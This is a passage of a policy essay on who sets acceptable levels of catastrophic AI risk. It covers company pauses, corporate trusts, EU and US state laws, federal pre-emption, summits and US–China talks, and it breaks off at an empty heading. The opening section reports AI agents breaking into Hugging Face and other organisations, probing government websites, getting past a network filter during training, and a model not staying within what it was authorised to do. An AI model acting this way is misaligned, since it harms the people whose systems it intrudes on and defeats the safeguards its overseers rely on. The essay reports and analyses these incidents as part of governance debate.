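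Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A capability threshold is of limited use if the developer doesn't notice what its models are doing.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named the Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible Critical level as the two developments that had made better safeguards urgent. The company had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported that OpenAI would also rewrite its safety rules.

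In July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. By the end of August it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. This went further than its policy clearly required, since neither of the conditional promises applied.

OpenAI's next pause was wider and followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional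 safeguards, so the company would also decide when the pause ended.

A few days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is the best example so far of a company giving up something valuable for safety, because OpenAI had a finished product to sell and competitors ready to take its customers.

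None of these accounts mentions an order from a court or regulator. Hugging Face could have sued over the break-in or gone to the police, but neither step would have given it a say in whether OpenAI went on training Astra. A US senator opened an inquiry into the attack in September, and the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies, but such inquiries can lead to penalties long after a training run has finished. Hugging Face's disclosure and the prospect of public anger surely made it harder for OpenAI to carry on, but OpenAI chose which work to pause and for how long.

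The pauses are good evidence that companies will hold back after an embarrassing failure. They are weaker evidence of how companies will respond to existential risk, because the companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to pause. A model that breaks into a customer's computers causes lawsuits and lost sales almost at once, but one that slightly raises the chance of extinction may cause no visible harm for years while its developer earns money from it.

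### What company leaders say about their own authority

On CBS in November 2025, Dario Amodei said that "no one" had elected him or Sam Altman. Ten months later, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating across the industry on how fast to develop AI, and cooperation between governments around the world. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

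In an interview with CBS the same month, Jo Ling Kent asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. When she pressed him on handing over Anthropic, he was less definite, speaking of oversight or joint governance by democratically elected governments, which he said would take years to arrange.

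Obsolete objects that Amodei also thinks AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses" could arrive as soon as next year. If both forecasts are right, company executives will have made the most important decisions before any joint oversight exists. The newsletter also cites a February podcast in which he suggested representative governments might help write Claude's principles, but said he wouldn't do this now because legislatures are so slow. Obsolete concludes that he will accept public input as long as it doesn't put him in a subordinate position.

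That reading is fair to what he has offered so far, but perhaps not to what he has proposed. Slowing AI development would give governments time to set up the oversight that he says would take years. If the companies could agree on a pace, Anthropic would also lose its main reason for dropping its pledge. But five executives would still be choosing the pace among themselves, with no more public authority than one executive deciding alone.

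Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, disagreed. On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay appeared, he suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can hold back without an agreement, but competition remains a worry, because a company that trusts its own judgement may also go ahead when the others have stopped. Under Anthropic's conditional promises, one careless competitor with a sufficiently powerful model would release Anthropic from its duty to match the others' precautions.

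Meta gave outsiders no chance to criticise its revised framework before applying it. The company announced the framework and its safety report on the Muse Spark model on the same day in April 2026, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the model's remaining risk acceptable under the new rules.

Employees joined the debate with a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. A letter can't bind a company, but staff know things that the public doesn't, and companies depend on them to build the models. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of the policy anonymously and promises not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance could read each risk report in full. Now at least 200 employees must see the full version. Anthropic says it restricted access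 because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company has grown.

### Trusts, foundations and outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body meant to protect the public interest against investors. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to let people with no financial stake in the company choose a growing share of its board, and eventually a majority. The trust could in principle replace directors who took too much risk, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change its terms without the trustees' consent.

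The trust has a smaller role in decisions about particular models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, normally decide whether to proceed and then inform the trust and the board. The trust and the board have to approve the report only if the risk across the industry is high and the company's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. The exception is well chosen, because a company could use that argument to justify almost anything. But the executives supervise the writing of the report, so they have a lot of influence over which arguments it uses.

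According to Anthropic, the trust gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic must commission a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. They may publish anything except confidential details, so they can embarrass Anthropic, but they can't overrule it. They have 30 days to comment, and their comments may arrive after the company has made its decision.

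OpenAI's arrangement looks stronger on paper. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the company's directors. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. The attorneys general could presumably go to court if OpenAI broke those terms, so they may be the outsiders who came closest to being able to force a pause in 2026. They could do so only by holding the foundation to its mission, not by setting a level of risk themselves.

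It is much less certain that the foundation would overrule the company's management. When the arrangement began, the two boards had nearly all the same members. OpenAI's earlier non-profit board also had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but when it did so, it reversed the decision within days. A board whose members work closely with management may use its powers only when management already agrees.

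The other three companies have ordinary corporate controls. Meta's board oversees compliance, but Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new governance section thin and finds little accountability to anyone outside the company. Companies also differ on when they would stop work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that eight of the companies it compared had described when they would halt development, but xAI had not. In its newer framework, xAI says it will proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable.

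Embedded evaluators would know more than outside reviewers who receive a finished report. An evaluator inside the company could have seen the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face, or warned that Astra's safeguards were not ready. It would still matter who pays the evaluators, whether the company can remove them and what they may tell the public. If they could only advise the chief executive, the company would have more expertise but would still decide alone. If they could suspend a release until the trust or the foundation had voted on it, management would no longer have the final word, but the public would still have no part in choosing who votes.

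## What governments have written into AI law

Legislators could take the decision away from companies by writing an acceptable level of existential risk into law. The frontier AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois set no such level. They describe the harms developers must consider and require developers to write down how they will assess those harms, but mostly let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. New York did pass a law against releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but replaced it about three months after the governor signed it.

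### How the European Union's rules work

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These risks come from the abilities of the most advanced models and could seriously damage public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

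A Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which published it in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign. According to the Commission, those that do can use the chapter on safety and security to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show it another way.

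Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to:

1. Identify the risks, including four compulsory ones: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.
2. Estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. A number will do, but so will a word such as "moderate".
3. Set measurable risk tiers, based on what a model can do, and explain why the risk is acceptable under them.
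4. Check the model against the tiers, with a safety margin in case the tests miss something or the safeguards fail.
5. Continue development or release the model only if the risk is acceptable by these criteria. If it isn't, they must add safeguards and assess the model again.
6. Send the criteria in full, and a report justifying the decision, to the Commission's AI Office before release.

The EU lets AI developers set their own limits on acceptable risk, but requires them to keep to those limits. If a developer decides that it can safely release a model that helps trained biologists make a dangerous virus, but not one that helps novices, it may not release a model that helps novices make one.

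CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that companies determine the level of risk "they deem acceptable themselves", but can't adjust it just before a release, because they have to set the criteria in advance. This constrains a company that has spent heavily on a model and then finds it more dangerous than expected. The constraint is weaker over several releases, since a signatory can revise its criteria if it records the reasons and notifies the AI Office. Anthropic revised the definition of one of its thresholds twice in 2026.

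The public has no role in choosing the criteria. Signatories must state whether governments or other outsiders influence their decisions to proceed, but they may answer that nobody does. The Code lists surveys and community consultations only as optional ways to learn about a model's effects.

### What the Commission could do about a lax criterion

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. If a developer's criteria allowed a model to cause a mass-casualty attack with a probability of 1% a year, nothing in the Act would forbid that figure. But the Code requires developers to set appropriate criteria and justify them, so the Commission could object that the developer had done neither.

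The Act then lets the Commission demand documents under Article 91 and test the model, or appoint experts to do so, under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can tell the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk if the tests raise "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The company could challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

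The Commission could therefore reject the 1% criterion, and if it rejected enough such criteria, companies would learn how much risk it tolerates. Officials would then be setting an acceptable level case by case, without a vote by any legislature. They would have a strong legal argument if their own tests found a danger. If they objected only to the criterion, they would have to persuade a court that 1% was too high, with no lower figure in the law to cite.

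They may also lack the staff. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the AI Office had excellent staff but too few of them, and wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. They said nobody there was responsible for following the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the office. Even a successful recall would apply only to the European market.

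### California's definition

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law of this kind. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

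- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's definition specifies the harm but not its probability, so a "material" risk could mean one in ten or one in a million. The definition also puts human extinction in the same category as an accident that injures 51 people. It excludes harm from the lawful activity of the federal government. Because the harm must come from a single incident, it also excludes the gradual loss of self-government that worries Lazar and Pascal.

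Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous abilities, but no official has to approve them. A company that breaks its own framework violates the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives companies an incentive to make weak commitments, because a developer that sets its thresholds so high that no model reaches them faces little risk of a penalty, while one that narrowly misses a strict promise can be taken to court.

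Publication provides some protection against this, because customers, journalists and employees can see a weak framework and complain about it. Companies also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally, but the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. The public may therefore know least about the models most likely to escape control before release.

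The legislature said that the leading companies already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. It wanted more transparency and acknowledged that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". A state department must review every year which models and companies the law should cover, but the review doesn't cover how much risk those companies may take.

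### The limit New York removed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

The "unreasonable" standard would have taken the final decision away from the company, though it didn't specify a probability. Courts already judge whether drivers, doctors and manufacturers have taken unreasonable risks, and a New York judge could have done the same for an AI developer. In the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Michael Atleson calls such duties "fundamentally different" from a requirement to describe risks.

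Hochul had signed the act on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed both the limit on releases and a requirement for annual independent audits. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

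The original limit would have been hard to enforce before a disaster, because the attorney general would have had to prove that a model posed an unreasonable risk, and the company could have called experts who consider the danger negligible. Even so, the threat of a lawsuit might have made companies more careful, and a judge could have considered whether a release was safe enough as well as whether the company had kept its promises. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the amended act, including further reporting requirements, but it probably could not restore a limit the legislature had just removed.

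### Audits without a common standard

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires the audits that New York had dropped. It also requires large developers to publish frameworks with thresholds they set themselves. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that from 2028 each developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must know about the safety of frontier models, report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and explain every deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

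*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, welcomes the law but notes that the audits confirm compliance with companies' "own standards". Suppose one developer sets its limit at a 5% chance of catastrophe and its model carries a 4% chance, while another sets its limit at 0.1% and its model carries a 0.2% chance. The first developer could pass its audit and the second could fail, although the second's model carries one-twentieth of the risk.

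Audits still help, because a company may not notice that it has broken its own rules, or may choose not to disclose it. They would help more if every company had to meet the same standard, and California came close to writing one. An early draft of SB 813 required the attorney general to approve private inspection bodies based on whether their plans ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A later draft, examined by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, proposed a state commission and an "advanced safety standard" for AI.

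Neither plan became law. In a letter to the bill's author, BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed amendments of 24 August that had removed the commission and the state's duty to develop minimum standards. It still opposed the amended bill. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations". Developers may pay these organizations to assess their models, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but they don't have to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the result as a "voluntary flexible framework".

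The law could still affect companies through the courts. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. BSA fears that this will pressure companies into audits the law doesn't require. Judges might gradually work out what a careful developer should do, but only from cases where people had already been harmed.

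| Law | Harm covered | Who sets the acceptable level | Consequences for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and Code** | Systemic risks from the most advanced models | The developer, who must justify it to the Commission | Withdrawal of the model, and fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| **California SB 53** | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
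| **California SB 813** | Risks from AI generally | Nobody | None for refusing an audit |
| **New York RAISE, December 2025** | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The legislature ("unreasonable"), with courts to interpret it | No release, and penalties of up to $30 million |
| **New York RAISE, as amended** | As in SB 53 | The developer | Up to $3 million per violation |
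| **Illinois SB 315** | As in SB 53 | The developer | Annual audits, and up to $3 million per violation |

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption, and the technology industry has pressed it to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration then tried to override state laws without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. In December 2025, an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such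 as Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, says neither the president nor the agency has the authority to override state laws this way.

These efforts may influence states even if EPIC is right. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May before any court had ruled. But Illinois passed SB 315 despite the administration's opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

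A federal statute would settle the legal question. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The act would cover developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and stop states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

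On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. If Congress required frameworks but no audits, for example, Illinois could keep its audits. A court or agency would have to decide which laws are stronger, which could be difficult if one state required faster incident reports and another stricter audits.

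A good democratic argument for a national rule on existential risk is that voters in Illinois alone shouldn't decide on a release that endangers everyone. The country's governors partly agree. On 22 November they proposed that Washington oversee AI risks of national and international scope while states keep their authority in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate nine days later, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia also wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he opposed a three-year override of the states, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

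The industry argues for consistent rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said at the same debate that companies need one standard they can follow in all 50 states. That is reasonable for reporting deadlines, which are 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. But a national standard would settle who decides the acceptable level of existential risk only if it set a limit or gave someone the power to set one. If Congress overrode the states without doing either, companies would keep choosing the level themselves, and no state could change that.

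### The White House accord

President Trump has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump described it as "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The title may mislead because Trump, according to Common Dreams, uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

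The accord leaves companies to police themselves, and Trump has ruled out slowing them down. A few days before the signing, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day itself he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Axios reported that by mid-September he had also rejected guardrails for AI, apart from a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Relying on one leader's judgement, with no published limit, is close to what Dahl called guardianship, even if voters elected that leader. It would also give people little to hold the president to until the next election.

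In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment gives the public an official to blame if the companies ignore the accord, but it doesn't make their promises enforceable.

### Bills on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, pause other advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Congress itself would decide on superintelligence and leave much of the detail on less powerful AI to the agency.

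An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would give officials a larger role. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing their systems. The department would also recommend permanent rules to Congress.

Both bills will lapse unless the current Congress passes them before it ends in January 2027, but their sponsors can reintroduce them. The next Congress may be more receptive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the midterm elections left Democrats with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, though some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against the idea to protect their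 own powers.

Sanders wants the new majority to ban superintelligence, but Trump could veto the ban. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.

### Britain and China

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI. In a 2023 white paper, the government argued that rigid new requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to technological change, so it relied on existing regulators. Labour promised legislation for the most powerful models after it won power in 2024, but the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no such bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

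Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the European drafters cited its recruitment of leading experts as an example to follow. The institute can find out that an AI model is dangerous, as it did with Astra, but it has no regulation to enforce. British voters therefore get some of the best information on AI risk that any government has, while the companies decide what to do about it.

China regulates AI services more closely. Its 2023 rules on generative AI give equal weight to development and security, and require security assessments for services offered to the public that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, at least 90% of a sample of a model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse.

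These limits mostly concern forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the state, and don't set an acceptable chance of catastrophe. They show that a government can turn the failure rate it will tolerate into a test when it cares enough about the result. But testing for forbidden content is far easier than testing for extinction risk, because inspectors can read a thousand answers and count the bad ones.

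### Whether to leave the level open

The best argument for not setting an acceptable level of risk in law is that nobody can measure the risk well enough to enforce a number. BSA similarly argues that audit methods differ between systems and are still developing, so a government that endorses some of them now may favour the wrong ones.

Defenders also point to the speed of change, and the EU's experience partly supports them. The AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations covered only a handful of models when the law passed. The Code's safety chapter was written for about 5 to 15 companies, but its drafters warned in 2025 that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

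But that threshold measures computing power, which gets cheaper every year. A limit on the probability of extinction wouldn't go out of date in the same way, because if a one in a million chance is too high today, faster chips won't make it acceptable. Tests of whether a model meets the limit will need frequent revision, which is a good reason to leave the tests to a regulator, but not to let companies choose how much risk to accept.

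The difficulty of measuring risk is a stronger objection, though only to setting a numerical limit. American regulators had no numerical safety goals for nuclear reactors until 1986, but they could refuse to license a reactor they considered unsafe. The American state laws on AI give no official a comparable power over a dangerous model.

Legislators who leave the acceptable level of risk open are choosing to let developers set it. Suppose one developer in California would accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and another would accept 5%. If both describe their thresholds honestly and follow their frameworks, both can release their models. Californians then live with the 5% risk, although no legislator voted for that figure and few would defend it in public. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, similarly argued in a post quoted by Common Dreams that "democratic government, not Big Tech"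 should set the agenda.

Legislators who distrust the estimates could require companies to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing a model above a stated capability threshold, and to prove that the model is safe enough. The regulator would have to publish its reasons, and a court could review them. The regulator might still make bad decisions, and it would delay useful models along with dangerous ones. But voters could replace the politicians who appointed it, and the legislature could add a numerical limit once the science could support one.

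## What states have agreed between them

A country can limit AI risk at home and still face danger from a model that another country allows. Since 2024, governments have discussed the problem at AI summits, at the United Nations, and in talks between the United States and China. They have not agreed on an acceptable level of existential risk or on a capability threshold.

### Two promises at Seoul

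At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish thresholds at which "severe risks posed by a model or system" would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company would decide for itself what was intolerable.

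Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union made a separate promise the next day. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The text they signed, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), is more tentative. The ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers to identify when risk would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations". They would do so "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris. China took part in the discussions but didn't sign.

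The governments promised only to identify severe risks, whereas the companies had promised to say which risks were intolerable. Calling a risk severe does not require a developer to stop work, because the developer may claim that its safeguards deal with it. The ministers' examples of severe risks were AI that meaningfully helps terrorists get chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. If governments had kept their promise in full, they would probably have produced a common list of dangerous capabilities, but companies could still have decided how much risk to accept with safeguards in place.

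### Paris and Delhi

The Paris summit of February 2025 set no threshold. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Both countries had changed governments since Seoul, which may partly explain the retreat.

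In February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration at the next summit, in Delhi. The United States, Britain and China all signed this time, but the declaration was voluntary and again set no threshold. It dealt largely with access to AI and its economic benefits. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

Governments have not agreed on a threshold since the Seoul plan. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The leading companies did publish safety frameworks, so the only part of the plan that has been carried out is the one that let companies choose their own limits.

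The table compares the summits with the other main efforts, including one treaty that exists only as a proposal.

| Effort | Who has a seat | How it decides | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI summits, 2024–26** | Invited governments and companies | Each chooses whether to sign | Nothing |
| **UN scientific panel** | 40 experts, serving as individuals | They write reports | Nothing |
| **UN Global Dialogue** | All UN members, with companies and campaigners taking part | The chairs summarise the discussion | Nothing |
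| **Call for red lines, 2025** | Anyone who signs | No procedure | Nothing |
| **US–China dialogue** | The two governments | By agreement | Political promises |
| **Draft superintelligence treaty, 2025** | Any country, but only the US and China on its council at first | Consensus on the council | Bans and inspections, if countries adopt it |

### The United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The secretary-general proposes the panel's members and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any country. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the first 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

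The panel publishes an annual report for governments to use, but it is not allowed to tell them what to do. It could therefore help estimate the risk without deciding how much to accept. A treaty would need a trusted estimate of the risk as well as a limit on it, and American and Chinese officials might each find it easier to accept an estimate from the panel than one from the other country's scientists. However, the panel is not allowed to study military AI.

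All UN member states have an equal right to speak at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first full meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Countries can object there to a danger that others impose on them, but they can't vote to stop it.

More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and to enforce the agreement. The journalist Maria Ressa announced their Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The campaign's examples of what to prohibit include letting AI control nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human permission. By late November 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

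Red lines appeal to diplomats partly because they don't require anyone to calculate the probability of extinction. But even a flat ban leaves a small part of the problem. If countries prohibit AI that can copy itself, and a model copies itself in one test out of 1,000, somebody must decide whether it has crossed the line and how many tests a model must pass before release.

### The US–China dialogue

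The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, prefer bilateral talks. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The announcement didn't specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

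VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes some of what the two governments would have to settle. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks they would first need domestic laws requiring companies to report incidents, and then a threshold for notifying each other. An AI agent breaking into computers in either country is one likely trigger for notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

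Triolo's first condition is demanding. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, so the American government could not have learned this from the company any sooner. An incident threshold also applies only after something has gone wrong. It could still make a later limit on risk easier to set, because reports of near misses would give both governments some of the evidence they now lack.

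Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

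After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The two countries had agreed in 2024 to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The new promise covers more kinds of warfare, but Bessent described no way to check whether either side keeps it, and it doesn't restrict the training of more powerful models.

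BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails", but Bessent's account doesn't confirm this. The article also says the leaders discussed superintelligence without going into what the word means, and they can't write an enforceable limit on something they haven't defined.

Rivalry limits what the talks can achieve. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to advanced AI chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries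 allow.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed plan for a binding limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. It contains a full treaty text with a commentary on each article. The researchers offer it as one way to carry out the prohibition that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for.

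The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can predict how much training would produce such a system, so the treaty limits the number of calculations used in training:

- **More than 10<sup>24</sup>:** Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- **Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>:** Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve in writing.
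- **Less than 10<sup>22</sup>:** Allowed without permission.

The upper limit on computing power for training is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model with about three times as much computing power as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, but developers could give them only a limited amount of further training.

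A cap on computing power would gradually stop working, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little more than four years a developer could do with 10<sup>22</sup> calculations what takes 10<sup>24</sup> today, without needing permission. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips. It describes restricting research as undesirable but unavoidable.

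### Checking that countries comply

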